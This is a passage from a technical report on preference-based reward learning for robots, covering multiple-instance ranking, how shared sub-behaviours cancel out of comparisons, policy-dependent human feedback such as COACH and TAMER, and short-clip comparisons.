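Now w = (0, 2) is enough. It gives b a lead of 1.2 over c and exactly 1 over d, with no shortfall, so the objective is 2.0. Moving any weight back to a would create a shortfall, so the algorithm stops. The learner attributes the preference to b and infers that the person cares about progress.

This is the lowest objective possible for these two runs, but the result depends on the starting point. If the algorithm starts with all the weight on a, the best w is (5/3, 0) and the objective is 4.17. Fragment a then has the highest score, so the next step leaves the weight unchanged and the algorithm stops. This solution implies that the person cares about smoothness. Both solutions rank the two runs correctly, but robots trained on them would behave very differently.

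Ties can also affect where the algorithm ends up, although they don't prevent it from converging, as Bergeron and colleagues point out. If the software always chooses the smallest weight on b that removes the shortfall, it picks 64% in the first round and 79% in the second, then stops with an objective of 2.86. Raising the weight on b and shrinking w together would bring the objective down to 2.0, but neither step can do both. An easy precaution is to give all the weight to the item with the highest score, which is always one of the best choices for v.

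### Finding the fragment to blame

The best-fragment rule explains why a run won. In the fumbled cup example, we need to explain why a run lost, and its worst fragment is a good explanation. Under a worst-fragment rule, run I beats run J if I's worst fragment scores higher than J's.

The same algorithm can handle this. Define a fragment's badness as its score with the sign reversed. The losing run then contains the fragment with the highest badness, so it "wins" on badness, and the two runs swap roles. The weights v now cover the losing run's fragments, and each fragment i of the preferred run gets a constraint:

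⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − (v₁⟨w, x₁⟩ + v₂⟨w, x₂⟩ + …) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

The swap also changes what we can infer about each run from an answer. Under the best-fragment rule, we learn that every fragment of the losing run scored below the winner's best fragment, but only that some fragment of the winning run was good. Under the worst-fragment rule, we learn that every fragment of the winning run scored above the loser's worst fragment, but only that some fragment of the losing run was bad.

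In the example, d is the sensible fragment to blame because it is both clumsy and unproductive. In the best solution, d does get the blame, scoring 1.5 while a, b and c score 2.5 each. This solution has w = (2.5, 2.5) and an objective of 5.0.

But the algorithm doesn't find this solution when it starts from equal weights. Its first step gives w = (0, 1.82), which counts only progress. Since c made less progress than d, the next step puts all the blame on c, and the algorithm converges there with w = (0, 1.67) and an objective of 5.17. With these weights, a scores 0.17 and c scores 0.33, so the preferred run has the worst fragment, and the learner gets the only preference it was trained on wrong.

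Trying several starting points and keeping the best result would solve the problem here, because there are only two fragments to blame. But with 20 comparisons and five fragments in each losing run, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign the blame, or about 95 trillion, and a learner can sample only a few of them.

Four years after MIRank, Bergeron, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *Fast Bundle Algorithm for Multiple-Instance Learning*, replaced the alternating steps with a method that works on the original maximum directly, so it needs no v. The maximum has kinks where one item overtakes another, and ordinary methods that follow a slope can have trouble there. A bundle method handles the kinks by storing the slopes it has already computed and using them together to choose the next step. The researchers report that computing time grows in proportion to the amount of data and that accuracy doesn't suffer.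 This makes larger datasets practical, and presumably more starting points too. But the function still has several valleys, so the method can still settle in one that isn't the lowest.

### Best fragment, worst fragment or sum

The additive rule from earlier in the report gives a third explanation for the same answer. The preferred run's features add up to (1.1, 0.9) and the other run's to (1.1, 0.5). The two runs have equal total smoothness, so only progress can explain the preference.

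| Rule | Weights (smoothness, progress) | Explanation of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Best fragment | (0, 2) | b was productive |
| Worst fragment | (2.5, 2.5) | d was clumsy and unproductive |
| Sum | (0, 2.5) | the preferred run made more progress in total |

All three rules fit the answer perfectly, and their objectives aren't comparable because the rules have different constraints. But they train the robot differently. The best-fragment and additive rules give smoothness no weight, so the robot may learn to lurch at every cup, while the worst-fragment rule weights smoothness and progress equally. More answers would help to separate these explanations, but only if the runs differ in ways that distinguish them.

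The best-fragment rule goes wrong when many small faults add up. Suppose one run has ten fragments that each merit a score of 8 out of 10, and another has one fragment that merits 9 and nine that merit 6. Most people would probably prefer the first run, which totals 80 against 63, but the best-fragment rule ranks the second higher because its best fragment scores 9 rather than 8.

The worst-fragment rule gets this case right but can fail in a similar way. If a robot hesitates slightly throughout a run and all ten fragments deserve a 7, the rule ranks that run above one with nine fragments at 9 and one at 6. A person might well disagree, unless the 6 was for something like spilling a cup of tea.

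Both rules also create odd incentives when used to train a robot. Under the best-fragment rule, a robot loses nothing by carrying on clumsily after one excellent fragment, because later fragments can't lower the best score. Under the worst-fragment rule, the safest plan may be to stop early, because more fragments can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged. For training, it is probably better to use the rule only to learn each fragment's score, and to decide separately how to combine the scores.

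Briggs, Fern and colleagues designed a method that labels single items from bag labels and works with different rules for combining items. Researchers still have to choose the rule, and for human judgments of robot runs the right choice may depend on the task. For example, a single collision could ruin a delivery, whereas a dance is more likely to suffer from stiffness throughout.

### Where one fragment ends and another begins

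Someone has to choose where to cut a run, and a bad cut can hide the behaviour the learner is looking for. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, give an example from image search. A program divided a photograph of a notebook on a table into regions, but because of the lighting, it put the notebook and the table in the same region. The photograph's label was correct, but none of its regions showed the notebook by itself.

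A one-second fumble can disappear in the same way inside a ten-second fragment if the learner describes the fragment by its average smoothness. If a cut splits the fumble in two, each half may look like an ordinary hesitation.

One solution is to use overlapping fragments of several lengths, so that at least one fits the fumble well. But there are too many possible fragments to use them all. A run of 2,000 time steps, as in the maze experiment, contains about two million contiguous fragments, and MIRank needs a constraint for every item on one side of each comparison. Neighbouring fragments also share most of their steps and so have nearly the same score, which makes the choice between them close to arbitrary. The learner can still locate the trouble to around the ninth second, which would be good enough for many purposes.

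Fragments in a run also depend on one another. Some tend to occur together, as when a bad grip leads to a slip. Doran and Ray's theory allows for this, within limits described below. Sometimes the value of one fragment depends on another, as with the table that the robot wipes twice, and a rule that scores each fragment by its own features can't express that. Longer fragments help because they can include both wipes, but they make the blame less precise. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) instead uses neural networks that score trajectories as bags.

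### When answers about runs are enough to judge fragments

A learner can predict which runs people will prefer and still be wrong about the fragments within them. Doran and Ray worked out when labels on bags are enough to learn about items. Their theory covers yes-or-no labels, but its main condition extends fairly naturally to preferences.

They explain it with spoons and forks. Suppose a learner has to learn what a spoon looks like from photographs labelled "spoon" or "no spoon". If every photograph with a spoon also contains a fork, and no other photograph does, the learner can't tell which of the two objects is the spoon. It can still label new photographs of the same kind perfectly by looking for forks. To tell the two objects apart, it needs to see a fork in a photograph labelled "no spoon".

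Doran and Ray turn this into a number, γ. Whenever a negative item turns up, the bag it is in must have a probability of at least γ of being negative. If γ is above zero, a learner with enough examples can identify the positive items as accurately as anyone likes. The number of examples needed for an error rate of at most ε is, up to a constant factor:

(1/εγ) × (V × log(1/εγ) + log(1/δ))

Here V measures how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is, and δ is the accepted risk that learning fails. Halving γ slightly more than doubles the number. When γ is zero, no amount of data is certain to help. Other researchers had proved that learning items from bags can be computationally intractable, and Doran and Ray showed that the hard cases in those proofs break this condition.

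The robot that only fumbles near the window poses the same problem. Under the worst-fragment rule, one well-chosen comparison would settle whether passing the window is what makes a run lose. If the person prefers a run that passes the window without a fumble to a run with both the pass and a fumble, passing the window can't be the worst fragment of the losing run, because the winning run contains it too. This assumes that the person makes no mistake and that the two passes are alike.

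The theory also implies that a learner can rank positive items above negative ones with ordinary supervised learning, by giving each item the label of its bag, even though many of these labels are wrong. A positive item always appears in a positive bag, while a negative item does so at most a fraction 1 − γ of the time, so a learner that estimates these frequencies well will rank the positive items higher.

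Doran and Ray tested this on 45 datasets of images, newsgroup posts and birdsong, using the items' true labels only to evaluate the methods. They measured how often a method gave a random positive item a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing would get 0.5. On average, the plain approach ranked first among five methods, and MICA, the source of MIRank's weights v, ranked last. The plain approach's lead over the best specialized methods was not statistically significant.

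The averages hide large differences between datasets. On the 20 newsgroup datasets, MICA scored between 0.54 and 0.70, while the plain approach scored above 0.9 on 11 of them but fell to 0.45 on one. On one of the image datasets, MICA scored 0.93 and the plain approach only 0.68. These results suggest that finding the best bag and finding the right item are different skills, but they don't test MIRank directly, because Doran and Ray used a nonlinear version of MICA with a different penalty on the weights and tested it on classification.

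It also partly supports the additive model, which adjusts every step of a run equally, much like giving each item the label of its bag. I would therefore want any robot experiment with MIRank to include this simple approach as a baseline.

More recent theory has not removed the difficulty. In *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression*, Applebaum, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and Giri (2024) studied bags that carry a number instead of a label, where the number belongs to one unknown item. They gave the first proofs that a model fitted to such data will also work on new data, 23 years after other researchers posed the problem. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon examined whether current algorithms for deep neural networks can learn about items at all, and found significant gaps. In *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from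 Feature Space to Probability Space*, Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that such networks can get worse while they are still learning how to describe the items. A robot that learns from camera images would also need to learn such descriptions, whereas MIRank started with 36 features that chemists had chosen.

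## Why people stop reacting to what already works

A learner can learn about a fragment only from answers that the fragment affects, whichever rule it uses to combine fragments. As a robot improves, fewer of its sub-behaviours affect the answers. Early in training, the kitchen robot may get stuck on the way to the table, and the person's answers reflect this. Later it crosses the room in almost every run, so her answers depend on what it does with the cup. Crossing the room has become a settled sub-behaviour, one that the agent performs in nearly every run.

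Feedback stops reflecting sub-behaviours that an agent already performs reliably, for two reasons. When two runs share a sub-behaviour, its value cancels out of the comparison, even for a perfectly attentive judge. People also judge an agent against what they have come to expect of it, so they can overlook a sub-behaviour even when the runs differ in it.

### How shared parts cancel

Suppose runs A and B share a part s, and each also has a part of its own, a or b. If utilities add up, then:

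U(A) − U(B) = [U(s) + U(a)] − [U(s) + U(b)] = U(a) − U(b)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this gap, as does the error model that Akrour and colleagues used for their robots, so the person's answer contains no information about s. The answer would be equally probable whether the shared part were worth −100 or +100.

Time shares give a concrete case. Run A spends 60% of its time walking and 40% turning. Run B spends 60% walking, 30% turning and 10% falling. In the order (walk, turn, fall), the difference is:

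(0.6, 0.4, 0) − (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (0, 0.1, −0.1)

The person prefers A. A learner that looks for the smallest weights that put A ahead by 1, as the 2011 robot system did, finds (0, 5, −5). Walking gets a weight of 0 because putting A ahead by 1 doesn't require any other value. Turning gets a positive weight only because it took up the time in A that B spent falling.

These weights fit the answer perfectly but are a bad guide to what the robot should do next. They give A a utility of 2 and B a utility of 1, but a robot that turned on the spot for the whole run would score 5. If the learner shows the person this spinning robot, she will presumably prefer A. The difference between these two runs is (0.6, −0.6, 0), so this comparison does involve walking. The smallest weights that fit both answers are about (4.4, 2.8, −7.2). Walking now has the highest weight, but the learner had to show a run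 without walking to find out that it mattered.

Runs in which the agent fails at a skill become rare as the agent masters it. If the agent walks properly in a fraction p of its runs, two randomly chosen runs differ in whether it walks properly with probability 2p(1 − p). These informative pairs make up half of all pairs when p is 50%, about one in 50 when p is 99%, and one in 500 when p is 99.9%. When p is 99%, a learner that asks about 15 random pairs has only a 26% chance of including an informative one.

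Multiple-instance ranking avoids exact cancellation because it doesn't add fragments up. If A wins, a learner using the worst-fragment rule ranks walking above, for example, falling. Under the best-fragment rule, the learner ranks walking below whatever made A win, which could be a trivial flourish if the rule describes the person poorly.

### How expectations change feedback

A person may also ignore a mastered skill when it does vary. Akrour and colleagues observed in 2014 that negative feedback usually concerns one or a few sub-behaviours. In *Machine learning and the expert in the loop*, Sebag (2014) imagined designers who wouldn't need to debug a program because they could "just say: No!" Someone who gives feedback mostly to object has little reason to mention a walk that went well, so it is reasonable to infer that experts take mastered skills for granted, though neither source makes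 that claim.

More direct evidence comes from research on numerical feedback, in which a person gives positive or negative marks while the agent acts. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) showed that these marks depend on the agent's current policy, so the same action can earn different marks at different stages of training even if the person's goals haven't changed.

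They built this finding into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats a mark as an estimate of the action's advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what the agent does on average in that state.

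Suppose a fumble is worth 0, a clumsy but successful grip 5, and a clean grip 10. The advantages change as the robot learns:

| What the robot does | Average value | Fumble | Clumsy grip | Clean grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% fumbles, 20% clumsy, 10% clean | 2 | −2 | +3 | +8 |
| 10% clumsy, 90% clean | 9.5 | −9.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| 100% clean | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

As the clean grip becomes routine, trainers praise it less and eventually not at all, and they treat a fumble as a more serious mistake. They start to criticise the clumsy grip they once praised. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 survey, describes this reversal as a common way of training, in which trainers give positive feedback for a sub-optimal action to improve the behaviour, then negative feedback for the same action once the behaviour has improved.

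People may stop reacting to what already works because they treat feedback as a message. Ho and colleagues reported in 2019, after three sets of experiments, that people are strongly inclined to use reward and punishment to communicate what they want, rather than to reinforce each good action. Someone who uses praise this way has little reason to repeat it once the learner has evidently understood, but a reinforcement algorithm may need the praise to continue.

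Researchers disagree about what people compare an agent's behaviour with when they give feedback. In COACH, the standard is the agent's current behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which presents COACH's neural-network successor, Deep COACH, describes feedback as a judgment of recent behaviour relative to the trainer's desired policy. The two standards coincide once the agent does what the trainer wants, but they differ early in training. If a robot's clumsy grip is better than its average but worse than the trainer's ideal, the trainer would praise it under the first standard and criticise it under the second.

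### Preferences based on regret

Knox and colleagues applied the second standard to preferences between runs in 2022. They proposed that people choose the run with less regret, meaning the run that falls less far short of the best the agent could have done. For each step, regret is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a run is the sum over its steps, and the model puts it into the usual formula:

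P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

A step that the agent performs as well as possible adds zero regret, however valuable the step is. Suppose one robot starts beside a table with ten cups and collects five, while another starts beside a table with two cups and collects both. The first run has the higher total reward, but the second run has zero regret. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the second run, while the summed-reward model predicts that they will prefer the first.

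This partly addresses the problem of comparing runs that start in different situations. Researchers sometimes encourage people to judge this way. Akrour notes that Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge the actions in a clip and not the agent's situation, such as how many lives it had left in a game.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's preferences better than summed reward did, and that reward functions learned with the regret model produced behaviour closer to what people wanted. They also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings.

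The regret model has less of an advantage on complete runs that start in the same state. If actions also have predictable results, a run's regret is the best possible total reward minus the total it achieved. The best possible total is the same for both runs, so it cancels, and the two models make identical predictions. Their predictions differ when the runs start in different states or when clips end before the consequences are visible.

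People don't follow either model rigidly. In three studies published in 2025, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen preference model. They showed people the quantities the model uses, trained them to follow it, or changed the wording of the question. All three interventions had significant effects. A researcher who wants answers to take settled skills into account can therefore try asking for this, for example by telling people to judge the whole run and not just the latest improvement.

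### Contrastive preference learning

If people's preferences reflect regret, the learner may not need a reward function at all. Hejna and colleagues used this idea in 2023 in a method called contrastive preference learning. It relies on a result for agents that receive a bonus for keeping some randomness in their choices. For the best such policy π, the advantage of an action is α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s and α sets the size of the bonus. The learner can therefore replace each advantage with the log of a probability and fit the policy directly to people's answers. Leaving out discounting, the formula is:

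P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(L(B) − L(A))), where L is α times the sum of log π(a|s) over the run's steps

This avoids a separate stage of reinforcement learning, but shared steps still cancel. If both runs contain the same walk, its log-probabilities appear in both L(A) and L(B), so the answer neither strengthens nor weakens it.

To keep the policy close to actions in the recordings, Hejna and colleagues also introduced a version that multiplies L(B), the losing run's sum, by a number λ between 0 and 1. Steps that appear in both runs then get 1 − λ times the push they would get from appearing in the winning run alone. With λ at 0.5, each answer makes the shared walk somewhat more likely, but the method does the same for any bad habit that both runs share.

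### The e-puck's rising and falling weights

In the 2013 experiments, the e-puck, a small robot, learned to drive up to another robot. Akrour and colleagues plotted the weights of all 16 states after each answer in three training runs. They found that some weights rose and later fell, and explained that these belonged to states between the start and the goal.

A simplified version with three states shows how this can happen. Let each list give the fractions of time spent far from the target, midway, and at the target:

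- Run 1: (1, 0, 0)
- Run 2: (0.3, 0.7, 0)
- Run 3: (0.3, 0.2, 0.5)

The person prefers run 2 to run 1 because the robot got closer, and then run 3 to run 2 because it arrived. Like the real system, the learner considers only sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, and it averages those that fit her answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it treats her answers as error-free.

| Answers so far | Far | Midway | At the target |
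|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 beats run 1 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Run 3 beats run 2 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

The weight on the midway state rises to 0.35 after the first answer and falls back to 0 after the second, although the learner keeps both answers and the person never changed her mind. The midway state first gained credit because it was better than the start. In the second comparison, the better run spent less time midway because it had moved on to the target, so the midway state lost that credit.

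Here the two runs spend different amounts of time in the midway state, and the learner treats that state as worse than the one that replaced it. This is correct in this case, because the person would rather see the robot at the target than halfway there. The mechanism differs from cancellation, which leaves a weight unchanged.

The lost weight didn't hurt the e-puck's performance, because the learner could still plan a route through the intermediate states. In general, a skill that leads to a rewarded result doesn't need its own reward.

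The danger is greater for skills that concern how a task is done. The kitchen robot has to cross the room to fetch the cup, so rewarding it for fetching the cup will keep it crossing the room. But it can fetch the cup just as well while scraping the furniture. If the person once cared about the robot walking carefully and the learner has since stopped accounting for this, rewarding the robot for fetching the cup won't restore the careful walk.

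### From silence to forgetting

When a person doesn't react to a robot's walk, she may think it was as good as usual, she may not care how the robot walks, or she may have looked away. A learner that treats every missing reaction as indifference will underrate the skills that people have stopped reacting to.

The "about equal" button in the 2013 system MAY shows how strong this effect can be. When the person pressed it, Akrour and colleagues recorded two answers, one that the new run was better and one that the old run was. If M is the gap above which people make no mistakes, these two answers together make a true gap of half of M only 28% as plausible as no gap, and they rule out a gap of M or more.

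That is sensible if the person values the two runs equally, but she may also press the button because both are bad. Suppose one robot walks for half its run while another stands still, and then both fall over. The person judges both attempts useless and presses the button. If the rest of the two runs is the same, the learner gives walking about the same value as standing still. It will need later answers to correct this, and those become scarce once every run includes walking.

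Numerical marks can also mislead a learner because they go out of date. In the grip example, the clumsy grip earned +3 early in training, and the clean grip earns only +0.5 once it is common. If the robot has stopped using the clumsy grip, that grip's latest mark is still +3. A learner that treats marks as lasting rewards and relies on the latest mark for each action will rate the clumsy grip higher and go back to it. The trainer will then criticise the clumsy grip, and the robot will have to relearn the clean one.

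*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports this kind of failure as a weakness of methods that ignore how people give feedback, and credits the observation to MacGlashan and colleagues. The trainer in this example is consistent, since all her marks agree with the table. The mistake is comparing marks from different stages as if they were on the same scale.

Neural networks can also lose skills for reasons unrelated to the person. Since one set of parameters controls many behaviours, training the robot to pour tea can disturb the way it walks. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The learner can repair the walk if people react to the deterioration, but if they react only to the tea, the walk may get worse for some time before anyone objects. Akrour asked whether networks that grow during training could avoid such forgetting, as part of a plan to reduce the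 number of answers that preference-based learning needs.

### Keeping a skill after people stop mentioning it

The simplest remedy for cancellation is to keep old comparisons, as Akrour and colleagues did in their 2013 systems. In the spinning robot example, the learner needs the second answer to learn that walking matters. If it later discarded that answer, the weights would return to (0, 5, −5) and it would have to show the spinning robot again.

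Comparisons stay useful longer than marks do. A comparison includes both runs, so its meaning doesn't depend on what else the robot was doing at the time. An old mark of +3 is hard to interpret unless the learner also knows how the robot was behaving when the person gave that mark. Even comparisons can become outdated if the person changes her mind.

Old answers don't help if none of them concerned the skill. The learner then needs to show runs in which it fails at the skill. Expected utility of selection, the rule the 2013 systems use to choose demonstrations, can select such runs without special instructions. If the learner is unsure whether walking is valuable, a run without walking might turn out to be excellent, so the rule can favour showing it. On a physical robot, this could mean deliberately showing a fall. Using a simulator or replaying a recording from before the robot mastered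 the skill is safer.

Some recent evidence seems to favour the opposite approach. In a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2024, users rank only trajectories picked at random from the agent's most recent ones. According to Akrour, this beat earlier methods that chose the questions on which several reward models disagreed most, and so used answers to make the reward model accurate everywhere. But recent runs of one policy differ only through the randomness in its choices, and Akrour asks whether people would find them hard to rank. Most tests in this field use simulated users, which never get bored and can detect any difference in reward.

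The two approaches are compatible. Most of a learner's questions could be about recent runs, with one in 20 reserved for a pair that contrasts a recent run with an old failure. Out of 500 questions, 25 would concern skills that the agent has already mastered. That is a small share, although nobody has established the right proportion.

For numerical feedback, the best-supported remedy is to treat marks as advantages. COACH makes an action more likely after a positive mark, in proportion to the mark, and less likely after a negative one. A mark of zero changes nothing, so a learned skill doesn't change when praise stops. MacGlashan and colleagues report that COACH converges to a local optimum when feedback depends on the agent's policy, and that they used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

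A local optimum is a policy that no small change would improve, though much better policies may exist. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally when feedback is based on the desired policy, on reward or on advantage. They proposed a variant, episodic COACH, and proved that it converges for all three types. This matters in practice because a learner usually can't identify which type of feedback its trainer is giving.

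Reading marks as advantages also assumes that the trainer knows how well the agent performs. Suppose the robot still fumbles 60% of the time and grips cleanly the other 40%, but the trainer sees several clean grips in a row. She thinks the problem is solved and stops giving praise. The clean grip still has an advantage of +6, but the learner receives a zero, which does not make it use that grip more often. MacGlashan and colleagues suggested studying how people picture an agent's policy and where they are wrong.

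They also suggested combining COACH with demonstrations and with rewards from the environment. Either could protect a skill that nobody comments on any more. A person who demonstrates how to fetch a cup will also demonstrate walking carefully across the kitchen, without having to think of the walk as worth praising.

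## Showing less: short clips and short time windows

When a person judges a whole run, the learner has to search all of it for the cause of her judgment. Researchers can narrow that search by showing her a shorter clip. If she judges a two-second clip, the cause must lie in those two seconds or in what she expects to happen next.

### Live feedback and reaction times

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people press one of two keys to praise or criticize an agent while it acted. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict how much praise each action will receive in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted praise.

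Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she judges it. The learner therefore only has to work out which action she was judging.

That is easy in a slow task. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a keypress referred to the latest placement. It is harder in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car rocks between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken another action before anyone could react.

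TAMER therefore spreads each keypress over recent actions, according to how long people take to respond. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. An action that began t seconds ago and ended t′ seconds ago gets this credit:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t′ to x = t

This is the probability that the keypress was about that action, assuming that it was about exactly one. The credits add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, so f is 2.5 in that range and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the trainer presses the "bad" key just as an action ends:

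| When the action took place | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 seconds ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

The learner averages its predictions for these actions, weighted by credit, and compares the average with the keypress. It then adjusts each prediction in proportion to the error and the action's credit. For example, if each action has its own prediction starting at 0, the keypress counts as −1 and the step size is 0.2, the four predictions fall by 0, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. Predictions for earlier actions don't change. Under the plain sum, one answer about a 30-second run would change the predictions for all 200 of its actions equally.

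Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, while the other methods that Knox and Stone list cleared five or fewer by that point. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents beat a standard algorithm tuned for performance over 20 episodes for the first five episodes. After that the two were about equal.

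When the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER doesn't update its predictions, since she may be satisfied or may have stopped watching. This way, the agent doesn't unlearn a sub-behaviour just because she stops giving feedback on it.

The narrow window works only if she judges quickly. If she takes two seconds, the action she means is about 13 steps back and gets no credit. Delays this long are plausible for judgments that need some thought. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of people labelling their own emotions, cites a typical lag of one to three seconds and an occasional lag of six. A window from 0.2 to 6 seconds would cover these lags, but it would spread the credit from each keypress over about 39 actions. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed or hidden results to future work.

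Live feedback also varies for reasons unrelated to reaction time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined feedback from 50 people on three games and found that nearly identical stretches of behaviour received very different values at different times. The paper treats this as evidence that people are inconsistent, but some of the variation may instead reflect the shifting standards described earlier.

### Short runs from the same starting state

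Comparing runs doesn't require quick reactions. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed showing an expert two short runs from the same state and asking which was better. The shared start means she can't prefer one merely because it began in an easier position. Each run lasted ten steps in Mountain Car and 300 in a bicycle-balancing task, where 300 steps was only a few seconds of riding.

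The learner estimates a policy directly instead of a reward for each step. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that stays closer to what this policy would have done. To measure closeness, it adds up the differences in state and action at every step. If d(A) is the expected total difference between run A and the target policy's run, then:

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ)

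Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and σ measures how noisy the expert's answers are. The learner uses the answers so far to work out which policies are plausible targets, then draws a sample of them.

Wilson and colleagues tested two rules for choosing questions. Query by disagreement picks a starting state and two plausible policies, and shows the expert a run of each policy from that state if the runs differ enough. The threshold is the difference at which the model predicts a 95% chance that she will answer correctly, so the rule tends to avoid the close pairs that people misjudge. Expected belief change generates many candidate questions, calculates how far each possible answer would shift the learner's beliefs about the target policy, and selects the question with the largest expected shift. It takes about ten times as much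 computation as query by disagreement.

A program simulated the expert in all the experiments. In Mountain Car, the learner needed more than 500 random questions to match what it achieved with 50 questions chosen by expected belief change. Many random policies behaved almost identically, so the learner gained little from comparing them. With the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself up into a handstand, the learner found the target policy after about 25 answers, even with random questions.

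The bicycle task depended on the starting states. From most positions the bicycle is already falling and no policy can save it, so all runs look equally bad. Wilson and colleagues avoided this by starting every run close to balance, which they could do because they knew which positions mattered. Akrour and colleagues objected that a person training a robot on a new task may not know this. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out in 2017 that many systems can't be reset to an arbitrary state, and that in a complex system, a randomly chosen state is usually one the agent could never reach.

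Using a simulated expert may also have made short runs look safer than they are. A good Mountain Car driver sometimes backs away from the goal to gain speed. The program compares each run with the target policy, so backing away counts in a run's favour when it is the right move. But a person who sees ten steps of a car rolling away from the goal may well prefer the other run.

### Clips of a second or two

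*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* dropped the requirement that clips share a start and cut them from whatever the agent was doing. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in simulated robot tasks (15 to 60 steps) and 1.7 seconds in Atari games (25 steps). A neural network predicted a reward for each step and was fitted to the preferences by summing these rewards over each clip, as usual. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximized the predicted rewards over time.

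Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw and to choose the clip in which better things happened. Their agent looks ahead, so the contractors didn't have to, unlike a TAMER trainer, whose agent doesn't look ahead.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Who compared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | mostly contractors |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | contractors |
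| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | the researchers |
| Running on one leg | 800 | the researchers |
| Driving level with other cars | about 1,300 | the researchers |

Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and between 30 minutes and five hours in total for each task. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were mixed. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing. They had contractors play each game for five minutes before judging it, because it is often hard to tell from a clip what a game is about.

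In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their judgements did better than one trained on the true reward. A clip that ends before the car passes another contains no success yet, so the raters seem to have looked ahead a little, despite their instructions, and this helped the agent.

Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames on the robot tasks, with a program giving the answers. Performance was much worse, and they concluded that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. They found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Raters took a while to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which this held, since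 shortening them further would have saved raters little time. The paper doesn't report the timings for different lengths.

By a rough calculation, short clips yield far more comparisons per minute of a person's time than whole runs do. Two one-minute runs can be cut into 40 pairs of 1.5-second clips. At three to five seconds per answer, a person can compare all 40 pairs in two minutes to three minutes 20 seconds. Watching the two full runs one after the other takes two minutes and yields only one comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time.

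But many of those answers may be uninformative. Suppose the only important difference is a one-second fumble that appears in one pair out of 40. A learner that picks pairs at random needs 91 questions for a 90% chance of seeing the fumble, while a comparison of the whole runs always includes it.

### Recovering step rewards from one score per run

If people can give reliable numbers, the learner may not need clips. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, showed how to estimate the reward of every step from a single score for each run. They assume that the score is the sum of the run's rewards, including some random noise. The learner counts how often each combination of state and action occurred in a run and looks for rewards r that minimize:

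Σ (score − predicted score)² + λ × (sum of the squared rewards)

The small number λ favours small rewards, which gives the problem a single solution. If each row of a matrix D holds the counts for one run and the list V holds the scores, the solution is:

r = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV

Here I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least-squares regression with a penalty.

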